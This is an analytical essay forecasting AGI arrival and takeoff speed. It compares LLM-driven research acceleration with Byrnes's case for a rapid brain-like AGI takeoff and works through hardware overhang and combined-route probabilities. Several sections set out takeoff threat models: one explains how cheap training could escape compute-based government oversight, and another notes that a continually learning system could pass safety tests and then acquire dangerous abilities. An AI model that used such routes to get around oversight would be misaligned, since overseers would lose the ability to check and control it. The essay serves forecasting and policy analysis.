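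The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain.

The threshold depends heavily on r, however:

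| Yearly gain in LLM efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.9-fold | 0.6 | 26% |

With the tenfold figure, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the fourfold estimate is very probably too high. It comes from a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain is about 4% per point, which is too low for every row of the table. Productivity at human tasks also overstates the gain in research effort, because research needs chips as well as labour.

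The 9% is an average over more than a year of releases, and the effect is probably growing. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, which is the closest thing to measuring taste. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Anthropic now publishes how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale it uses, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI at least collaborated with people, and none was at AL5.

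Even so, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The remaining work soon becomes the bottleneck, as human code review already has at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*.

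The newest measurement, METR's 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, has an interval that extends both above and below a doubling. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, so the faster pace is not necessarily self-sustaining. The pace would have to keep rising without those additions to show that the feedback sustains itself.

A test of AI agents working alone suggests that their returns on spending fall quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors had already optimised heavily. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1% gain. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about a company with thousands of agents working on many problems.

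METR (2026), a note that shares two authors with the paper, concludes that no proposed bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a small METR forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Those forecasts now look somewhat low, given how far Anthropic's pace has already risen, although one company's capability index doesn't measure effective compute.

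Lifland's estimates of 30% within one year and 60% within three are still a reasonable starting point for the LLM route. The 2026 measurements are mostly evidence that takeoff might begin earlier. They provide much less evidence about its speed, which depends on how quickly research taste improves after AI takes over the coding. A controlled trial in which new models raised research productivity by 15% or more per index point would be a good reason to increase both estimates.

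## Estimating takeoff speed if a different learning algorithm comes first

Most inputs to a takeoff forecast for LLMs would no longer be useful or meaningful if AGI came from a fundamentally different learning algorithm. Forecasters would then have to rely on weaker evidence, mainly the human brain, game-playing programs and the way earlier technologies developed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes the most detailed case that takeoff would be very fast in this scenario.

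### How Byrnes gets from the cortex to a two-year takeoff

1. The human cortex shows that a fairly simple, general learning algorithm exists, and AI researchers haven't found it yet.
2. An AI using such an algorithm would not get its abilities by copying people, so it would have to climb to human level unaided.
3. Anything that could stop it from reaching ASI would also stop it from doing anything impressive. Most of the research therefore comes before the first impressive result.
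4. After that result, reaching ASI takes only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research.
5. Training runs are short and cheap, so the system goes from "seemingly irrelevant" to ASI in 0 to 2 years.

The first premise comes from biology. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks it starts out nearly random and that almost all the knowledge stored in it is learned. Its design must fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and no simulation built on those theories has a practical use.

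To support the second premise, Byrnes points to children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doesn't think an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

The third premise is the least secure, and it depends on what counts as impressive. By Byrnes's low standard, a system is impressive if it helps with AI research, opens up a large new market or just seems intelligent. LLMs met that standard long ago. But a new kind of AI would attract little attention or money until it did something LLMs couldn't, and he thinks that would already require most of what ASI requires. Shortly before ASI, the new field might be as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, with a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters.

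He expects the last stretch to be easy because people already know many ways to improve on a brain. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned.

The timing in the fifth premise is a little optimistic even on Byrnes's own assumptions. He expects training from scratch to adult level to take a couple of weeks, and assumes that AI would learn at least 100 times as fast as people do. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten 20 years of learning to about ten weeks, and shortening it to two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500 times. At ten weeks per run, researchers could complete ten runs in two years, learning from each before starting the next. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single run passing both thresholds within the same week.

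Byrnes also measures takeoff from a much earlier point than most LLM forecasts, which start counting when AI takes over coding. LLMs have not reached superintelligence in the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019, but he expects a new paradigm to get there in two. He still held this view in early 2026, when he told Liron Shapira that he expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

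### Two opposite reasons to expect a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described takeoff speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and AIs put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom meant the formula as a way of thinking, not a calculation. But if recalcitrance stands for the number of person-years of research needed to reach ASI, dividing it by the number of researchers gives the time in years.

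Byrnes says the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years of research, while his own estimate is 0 to 30. The table uses 3 million for *AI 2027*, and its numbers of researchers are invented.

| Case | Research needed | Researchers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's highest figure, small group | 30 person-years | 15 people | 2 years |
| *AI 2027*, after automation | 3 million person-years | 6 million AIs | 6 months |
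| *AI 2027*, without automation | 3 million person-years | 3,000 people | 1,000 years |
| Byrnes's figure too low by a factor of 100 | 3,000 person-years | 300 people | 10 years |
| The same, after the field attracts attention | 3,000 person-years | 3,000 people | 1 year |

In *AI 2027*, improving AI is hard and gets harder, but AI supplies so much research labour that progress is fast anyway. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because little work remains, even if research effort never increases. Evidence that LLMs speed up AI research only weakly would therefore delay the takeoff in *AI 2027* but hardly affect his forecast.

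The last two rows show that if his estimate of 30 person-years is 100 times too low, a small group couldn't reach ASI quickly or in secret. Takeoff could still be fast once an impressive result drew in thousands of researchers, though real projects can't be divided among people as neatly as they are in the table.

In Byrnes's account, AI can reach superintelligence without improving itself. He told Shapira that anyone who can build human-level AGI can also run it faster and make a million cooperating copies, and he would call the result superintelligence. On this point he disagrees with Yudkowsky, who emphasised how good AI would become at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI with that ability would already be past the critical stage.

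Whether a million copies amount to ASI depends on the definition. They could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard, which compares ASI with large groups of experts, but might not meet the AI Futures Project's, which compares it with the best individual humans.

### Whether AlphaZero is a good comparison

Byrnes compares the new paradigm with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that bringing such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

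Greenblatt checked this against a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, about the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human. Reaching 4000 therefore took less than three times as much compute as reaching 2400. Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast.

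Allowing for that, he estimates that a tenfold increase in compute raised the program's skill by two to four standard deviations of skill among human players. He puts a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play at 7.5. Going from the first level to the second would take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For general AI near the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

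The next table shows calculations for the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations. The third column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the fourth assumes that the developer already has 1,000 times the compute it needs at the start.

| Gain in skill per tenfold compute | Compute for the whole climb | Time with no spare compute | Time with 1,000 times the compute available |
|---|---|---|---|
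| 4 standard deviations | 24-fold | 1.4 years | no wait |
| 2 standard deviations | 560-fold | 2.8 years | no wait |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000-fold | 4.6 years | 1.6 years |

AlphaZero therefore supports Byrnes only if developers have plenty of spare compute when the new algorithm starts to work. Without spare compute, even the most favourable row gives a takeoff of more than a year.

The wider history of these games fits Byrnes's view less well. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that programs built on human games and rules of thumb got quite close to the best players. Byrnes replies that the earlier Go programs correspond to LLMs, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new paradigm. Greenblatt answers that if so, LLMs would first automate a large part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best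 humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That would still be a fast takeoff, but it would need far more computing power than a small project has.

Games also provide unlimited practice and an exact score, whereas an AI that starts a company has to wait for customers. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks learning is limited mainly by the supply of such data. Byrnes says ASI wouldn't know everything at first but would learn very fast. It might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, for instance, and become a world expert after a day of reading and trying out the code. He also imagines one AI running hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once.

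These replies are convincing for subjects an AI can learn from text and computers, which include most AI research. They are weaker when each experiment takes months and the next one depends on its result, because running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten the wait.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument for gradual progress in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

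The argument applies to any paradigm. Byrnes expects developers to reach human level first and then make the system faster and larger and run more copies of it. Christiano's reasoning suggests that they would do this earlier, to make up for a poor algorithm. A system that learns at a tenth of human efficiency could still be useful if it ran on enough chips, and each later improvement would then be a modest step.

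Greenblatt expects the first successes with a new learning algorithm to use a great deal of compute, because developers can usually scale up an inefficient method before they find an efficient one. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train ASI on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. The early versions might also work alongside LLMs, which would tie the new paradigm to existing trends. He adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. Modern LLMs took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

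Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI will work badly before it works well. But he thinks the bad versions won't impress anyone, since LLMs will do the same things better and more cheaply. By the time brain-like AGI can do something important that LLMs can't, he thinks ASI will be at most 30 person-years of work away.

That reply implies that as LLMs improve, a rival algorithm has to be more capable before anyone notices it, so more of its development happens in obscurity and the takeoff people see gets shorter. But better LLMs also make it harder to believe Byrnes's expectation that ASI will arrive in a world much like that of 2025.

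Another commenter, who spent years in a laboratory that modelled the cortex, hopes for a long period in which brain-like systems publicly learn badly, because that would give people time to take the danger seriously. Byrnes says this period began decades ago. Researchers already study these algorithms in toy models and try to make them run efficiently on ordinary chips. If so, there are already warning signs, but few people outside the field would recognise them.

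The two sides also disagree about whether imitating people would help. Greenblatt expects developers to mix the new algorithm with large amounts of human data, perhaps 10^26 FLOP of training on the best material, to get useful results earlier. Byrnes thinks this would do more harm than good, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a remark it doesn't understand, whereas a person would ask what it means. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from what others say and do, and that LLMs trained on other people's code get better at many tasks. Greenblatt's position is easier to defend because it holds if developers find even one good way of using human data.

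### How complicated the brain's algorithm is

The brain's evolution is some evidence that progress would be gradual. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate innovations. A commenter suggests there could be 20. Researchers who had found only some of them might get an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and could then need years to find the rest. The same commenter asks why needing a lot of work to get the first impressive result should mean that little work remains.

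Another reader answers that copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked. Somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Rat brains might also contain all the basic ideas, in which case the step from rat to human could mostly be a matter of size.

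Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn. Byrnes replies that people overestimate the relevant complexity. For example, the brain contains detailed instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting, which AGI doesn't need. He also expects that once researchers understand the algorithm in outline, they can look up missing details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

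None of this shows how many innovations remain or in what order researchers will find them. Progress will look sudden if the most important one comes last, whereas finding it early will produce useful but limited systems first. Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years assumes something close to the first case, and evidence about the cortex alone isn't enough to support that assumption.

### The search for a bottleneck

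Byrnes challenges his critics to say what would slow takeoff down. He argues that a slow takeoff needs some obstacle that is hard to remove, so it isn't enough to reply that developers would already have used each easy source of improvement. The obstacle would have to allow impressive results and yet prevent ASI even after hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes says he can't think of one that would.

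Greenblatt names computational efficiency. The first system to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he expects the improvement from there to the brain's efficiency to take a while. The time depends on how fast the algorithm improves:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold, the usual estimate for LLMs | 6.3 years |
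| 10-fold | 3 years |
| 32-fold | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 1 year |

To close the gap within Byrnes's two years, the new algorithm would have to improve about ten times as much each year as LLM algorithms do. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that LLMs are a poor guide here because the main sources of their improvement wouldn't carry over to brain-like AGI.

Efficiency is a good answer to his challenge, but it doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. A developer with enough chips could reach ASI with an algorithm that was still much less efficient than the brain.

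Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about timing than it might seem from their argument. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, depending on when you start counting, with some chance of about a decade. That range overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 2 years. Greenblatt puts the chance of the extreme scenario at only about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's view allows for that scenario but doesn't require it.

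Greenblatt also thinks recent history counts slightly against a sudden takeoff. People who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment in AI before AGI, and that investment has happened. He treats this as evidence of about two to one against a sudden takeoff, which would lower a 30% chance to about 18%.

Byrnes in effect answers that the investment went into a different technology. He and Shapira compare LLMs to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. A heat tile for a spacecraft doesn't improve aeroplanes and earns no money until the rocket flies, so a healthy aviation industry is little guide to how close the rocket is. The comparison explains why progress toward the next paradigm might go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that any is happening.

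### Hardware overhang

The result of this dispute depends largely on how much computing power is already installed when the new algorithm arrives. A hardware overhang is installed computing power that a new, more efficient algorithm could use at once. For example, if a training run needs 10^24 FLOP and a company can supply 10^27 FLOP a year, the company could do 1,000 training runs in a year, or nearly three a day.

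If each run takes ten weeks, the company's thousand runs a year give it only about five rounds of learning from experience, with 200 runs in each. That is still a large advantage over a field where one frontier run uses most of the available chips.

The chips could also run the finished system. At 10^14 FLOP per second, Byrnes's upper limit for a human brain, one copy running day and night uses about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP a year. The company could run roughly 320,000 copies, which would work as many hours as 1.4 million full-time employees. If ASI needed another 30,000 person-years of research, a thousand times Byrnes's highest figure, copies as good as human researchers could in principle do it in eight days, though waiting for experiments would make it take longer.

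If each copy of the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute, the company could run only about 320 copies, and the same research would take more than 20 years. Byrnes could therefore be badly wrong about the remaining research and still be right about a fast takeoff, as long as the first human-level system needs little compute to run. If it needs a lot, takeoff could be slow unless researchers quickly make it more efficient.

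An overhang could also produce the pattern Kokotajlo suggested, in which takeoff is faster if AGI arrives later. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year and spending stays flat, a five-year delay raises the number of possible runs from 1,000 to 7,600 a year. If spending also keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the number reaches about 740,000.

The company has to be able to run the new algorithm on its chips, though. Byrnes expects graphics chips to work well enough for a new paradigm after some software development, since engineers designed them for images and later used them for many kinds of AI. One commenter agrees but thinks the conversion could take years if the algorithm is poorly suited to the chips. An algorithm that needed brain-inspired hardware would have no overhang until factories produced that hardware.

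### Systems that are neither language models nor brain-like

Byrnes's argument covers one kind of non-LLM system, brain-like AGI. Greenblatt doesn't put most of his probability on brain-like AGI even if something very different from LLMs comes first, and another commenter expects a wide range of possible next paradigms. Some of these could lead to a slow takeoff.

Suppose, for example, that a system learns from robots and each generation needs 100 million hours of new experience. A developer with 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need about 16 months to collect it. Five generations would take almost seven years, and more chips would not shorten that. If the developer doubled the fleet for each new generation, five generations would take about two years and eight months, provided that factories could build the robots in time.

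World models that learn from video would have an easier start, because plenty of video already exists. But processing it takes a lot of compute, and a system that needed most of the world's chips would have no compute overhang to exploit. Such a system might also be profitable in factories long before it reached human level, which is the kind of gradual progress Christiano described.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander makes a more general case for continuity. He expects a new paradigm to start where LLMs stop working and to continue "at the same rate". He argues that earlier paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after extra compute stopped improving an old method's results.

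Alexander is probably right about the starting point, at least for systems that large companies adopt. A company has little reason to switch until the new method can at least match the old one. Byrnes agrees that a new paradigm will struggle for attention until it can do things LLMs can't. But we can't infer from this how fast progress will be after the switch. Alexander also points out that companies have already scaled up, which is a reason to expect an overhang. That would make progress faster than before, not equally fast.

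A forecaster can combine these possibilities by estimating how likely a non-LLM system is to be brain-like. The table measures time from the point where the system could replace an AI company's coding staff, as Lifland's estimates for LLMs do. The figures for brain-like systems, a 60% chance of ASI within one year and 85% within three, are assumptions that are closer to Byrnes's view but allow for Greenblatt's objections. The figures for all other systems are Lifland's 30% and 60%, used for lack of a better estimate.

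| Chance that the system is brain-like | ASI within one year | ASI within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 65% |
| 40% | 42% | 70% |
| 60% | 48% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, takeoff is somewhat faster than on the LLM route, but by much less than Byrnes's essay suggests. Anyone who thinks the most likely alternative has to learn from robots should use lower figures for the other systems, which could make this route slower than the LLM route.

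### What cheap training would mean for oversight

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on frontier training needing huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 10^24 FLOP run in the example above would fall below that threshold.

The number of groups that could train such a system depends on how much compute it needs. The figures below are based on one H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

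| Training compute | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP, implied by Byrnes's estimates | about 60 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 950 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 950,000 |

A small company or a university department could obtain sixty chips. Byrnes expects that once researchers have developed the new paradigm, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train ASI from scratch. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the giant data centres were and what code they ran.

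Greenblatt is more hopeful on this point. If the first successful system needs a very large cluster, inspectors could find it there, and governments would have some time before the method worked with far less compute. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in about six years. If efficiency grows 32-fold each year, the same drop takes two years. Inspectors would need to recognise what they had found and act on it within that time.

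One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that limits on compute would bring AGI closer by pushing companies to look for more efficient algorithms. This is plausible if companies currently neglect such algorithms because buying chips is easier, but limits would also leave them with less compute for testing new ideas.

Byrnes doesn't think regulating the research itself is realistic either, since much of it consists of openly published experiments with small models. He mentions that the United States once tried to restrict exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the restriction as unconstitutional.

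A group that was well ahead and kept its algorithm secret could slow takeoff by pausing to run tests, but Byrnes expects this to add months at most. The tests would also be harder to interpret than tests of a frozen LLM, because a system that keeps learning might fail a dangerous task during the test and work out how to do it afterwards.

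## Combining the routes into one forecast

AGI arrives as soon as any route reaches it, so a forecaster who has estimated the LLM route and the non-LLM route separately can treat them as competitors. If the two are independent,

P(no AGI by year t) = (1 − M(t)) × (1 − X(t))

M(t) is the chance that LLMs would reach AGI by year t if nothing else got there first. X(t) is the same chance for the non-LLM route. If the two routes are independent, the chance that AGI has arrived by year t is 1 − (1 − M(t))(1 − X(t)). Each invention should count towards only one route. For example, a new kind of memory that developers add to an LLM should raise M(t) but not X(t).

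Forecasters can easily use the wrong number for M(t). For example, Greenblatt's 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, so using it as M(t) would overstate the chance of AGI unless the forecaster was already nearly sure that AGI would arrive by then.

### A worked example over ten years

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose LLMs have a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years. For the other route, the waiting-time rule gives a 38% chance if any advance as large as deep learning is enough and developers can use it immediately. If only one in three such advances is enough and development takes three years, the rule gives 13%.

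In the optimistic case the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.62, or 69%. In the pessimistic case it is 56%. Someone who is certain that LLMs can't reach AGI would get 38% and 13% in the same two cases, respectively. The table covers the cases in between and varies the chance that LLMs reach AGI.

| What the other route needs | LLMs 0% | LLMs 20% | LLMs 50% | LLMs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any such advance, usable at once | 38% | 51% | 69% | 88% |
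| Any such advance, three years of development | 30% | 44% | 65% | 86% |
| One advance in three, usable at once | 17% | 34% | 59% | 83% |
| One advance in three, three years of development | 13% | 30% | 56% | 83% |

Most of the gap between the rows comes from the share of advances that are good enough. Lowering that share from all to one third cuts the other route's chance by 21 points, while adding three years of development cuts it by only 8. The gap narrows as the LLM route becomes more likely to succeed. With a 50% chance for LLMs, the 25-point gap in the first column shrinks to 13 points, because half the time LLMs lead to AGI whether or not the other route does.

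The chance that the LLM route succeeds matters more than anything else in the table, and forecasters can't estimate it precisely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the parameter for superexponential growth in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The ten-year window ends in 2036, so forecasters who disagree about the shape of this one curve can disagree about whether the LLM route will succeed by then.

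The second route also brings the median date forward. If LLMs have the same chance of success every year, a 50% chance over ten years puts the median at ten years. Adding the second route shortens it to about eight and a half years in the pessimistic case and just under six in the optimistic one.

### Weighting the takeoff estimates

A combined takeoff estimate gives each route a weight equal to the share of cases in which it arrives first:

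P(ASI within a year) = w × T + (1 − w) × U

Here w is the share of arrivals in which LLMs come first, T is the chance of ASI within a year on the LLM route, and U is the same chance on the other route. If each route's yearly chance of success stays constant, w follows from the ten-year figures:

w = ln(1 − M) / (ln(1 − M) + ln(1 − X))

With 50% for LLMs, this gives 59% in the optimistic case and 84% in the pessimistic one, so 75% of arrivals is a reasonable middle value. If we use Lifland's 30% for LLMs and assume 70% for the other route, the combined chance is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 40%.

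The 70% suits a forecaster who finds Byrnes mostly convincing. It is well above the 36% to 48% that came from mixing brain-like systems with slower ones. The next table uses 42% instead.

| Share of arrivals in which LLMs come first | Other route 42% | Other route 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 35% | 46% |
| 75% | 33% | 40% |
| 84% | 32% | 36% |

The result stays between 32% and 46%, and a forecaster can move it far only by believing both that the other route will probably come first and that its takeoff will be very fast.

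The calculation only makes sense if both takeoff figures start and end at the same points. Lifland measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to ASI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, he gives a median of two years for this, which fits his earlier 30% within one year and 60% within three. METR's note measures takeoff from the superhuman AI researcher to ASI, which leaves out the period in which AI learns research taste. If that period and the rest each took eight months, the same events would be a 16-month takeoff by Lifland's definition and an 8-month takeoff by METR's.

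Byrnes measures takeoff from an earlier point than either of them. The scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* begins with a system that is still "unimpressive". Suppose such a system takes 18 months to become ASI and could replace an AI company's coders after 15. Its takeoff would last 18 months by Byrnes's measure but three by Lifland's, so it would count towards the 70%.

Labels such as "fast" don't help match the estimates, because their definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues note that Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, and moderate if it lasted months to years. Most takeoffs of just under a year would therefore be moderate by his standard. Christiano defines takeoff speed by how quickly the economy doubles, so a takeoff inside one laboratory could end before it showed up in that measure.

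LLMs might automate coding and then help discover the different kind of AI that becomes ASI. This still counts as an LLM takeoff, because Lifland measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, which LLMs would have reached first. His 30% should already allow for whatever the automated researchers find. Giving such cases 70% would change the starting point partway through the takeoff.

### When one route affects the other

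The routes aren't really independent, since they compete for the same researchers and chips, and progress on one can help the other. The formula can allow for this:

P(no AGI by year t) = (1 − M) × (1 − X′)

X′ is the chance that the other route produces AGI within the window in the cases where LLMs don't. The other route adds to the total only in those cases, because in the rest LLMs produce AGI anyway.

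LLMs could speed up the search for their successor. The pessimistic case allows three years for development, which leaves seven years to make the discovery. If LLMs double the pace of the search after the first three of those seven years, researchers will do as much as they would in 11 years at today's pace, and the other route's chance rises from 13% to 19%.

LLMs may not speed up the search for new architectures when they can't reach AGI themselves, which is when the speed-up would matter. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of scepticism in which current architectures can't reach AGI and can't invent the architectures that would, because both take conceptual leaps that LLMs don't reliably make. On that view, LLMs help the search most when they would have reached AGI by themselves, so X′ stays near 13%.

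LLM success could also draw talent and money away from the search. If that halved the effort from the start, the chance would fall to 7%. The table shows how both effects would change the forecasts for the date and the takeoff, with the two routes' takeoff figures kept at 30% and 70%.

| Assumption | Other route within ten years | Either route within ten years | LLMs come first | ASI within a year |
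|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 13% | 56% | 84% | 36% |
| LLMs double the pace of the search after three years | 19% | 59% | 77% | 39% |
| LLM success halves the search effort | 7% | 53% | 91% | 34% |

Help from LLMs brings AGI forward and makes a fast takeoff more likely. But LLMs also draw talent and money away from the other route, which delays it and lowers the chance of a fast takeoff, at least while that route's takeoff estimate stays fixed. The diverted money goes into LLMs, however, and if it raised their chance from 50% to 53%, the total would return to 56%.

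The takeoff figures probably shouldn't stay fixed. A successor that LLMs helped to find would start with automated coders and large data centres already in place, and one delayed by a lack of funding would have even more chips available. Both are reasons for a figure above 70%.

The drain hasn't left the alternatives short of money. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* lists Nvidia, which earns most of its revenue from the present boom, among the investors in LeCun's AMI. The company started with about a dozen employees, which suggests that capable people are scarcer than funding. Some are leaving the large laboratories. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that researchers who had worked on Google DeepMind's Genie world models founded Emulate and were still negotiating the round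 in September. World models may add to LLMs instead of replacing them, so not all of this money counts as funding for the other route.

The effect could also reverse if LLMs stall and laboratories then turn to other methods, as Alexander predicts in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. LLM failure would then raise X′, and the increase would be larger the earlier the failure became obvious. A stall in 2028 would leave eight years of the window for a well-funded search, compared with one year after a stall in 2035.

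A participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's release of o1 as a sign that laboratories aren't too committed to their methods to innovate when returns diminish. The release is fair evidence about changes within the LLM route, but o1 was still an LLM, with more reinforcement learning, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would abandon text prediction.

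Some obstacles would hold back both routes, such as a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips. A 10% chance of an obstacle that blocks all progress for the whole decade would lower the 56% to 51%. Legal limits on large training runs, by contrast, would slow LLMs far more than an algorithm that needs few chips, so they should lower M more than X.

### Common errors in combined forecasts

One error is to conclude that AGI must be far away because LLMs can't reach it. Forecasters make this error when they rule out LLMs and move the date to the middle of the century without estimating any other route. In the worked example, AGI still has a 13% to 38% chance of arriving within ten years if LLMs are ruled out. A vague "decades away" may also be a habit. Sarma and colleagues mention limited data suggesting that past forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year it was. Ruling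 out LLMs should still make the forecast much later. If the forecast barely changes, its author has probably kept a short timeline after rejecting the main reason for it.

It is a mistake to assume a paradigm shift and then keep using the LLM doubling time after it, as Alexander does. Suppose LLMs stall at a 200-hour time horizon and a successor takes over at that level in mid-2032. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 3.3 doublings. If the successor doubled every 4 months, as LLMs did, it would get there in mid-2033. If it doubled every month, it would get there in autumn 2032, and if it doubled every year, in autumn 2035. A forecast should include all three dates unless there is evidence about the new system's growth rate.

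Forecasters can easily count general caution twice. Lifland's adjusted median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, already includes a delay for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. Suppose another forecaster takes that median and halves the chance of success by that date, from 50% to 25%, because LLMs might have limits nobody has foreseen. The date already accounts for much of that worry. The forecaster can catch this error by checking whether two adjustments rest on the same reason, and can avoid it by either applying the discount once to the model's own output or using Lifland's adjusted date unchanged.

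The same adjusted forecast can cause double counting in the other direction. Lifland predicts when an Automated Coder will exist, whatever kind of AI it is. A forecaster who uses Lifland's distribution for the LLM route and then adds a non-LLM route may count some non-LLM successes twice.

Late AGI doesn't by itself imply a slow takeoff, although the two tend to go together in the AI Futures Project's model. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have research speed-ups that accelerate at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. If AGI comes late because ideas get harder to find, takeoff should be slow. But if it comes late because the right algorithm took a long time to discover, there could be a large hardware overhang by then, which would allow a fast takeoff. It is therefore a mistake to push the date back and lengthen the takeoff to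 match without saying why AGI was late.

Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI could arrive soon and the path from there to ASI could still be gradual.

Averaging published dates often mixes milestones that lie decades apart:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | mid-2028 |
| METR's simpler model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
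| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The average of the four dates is about 2056, but none of these forecasts places an event in that year. The survey dates are also unstable, since the medians for the last two rows were 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

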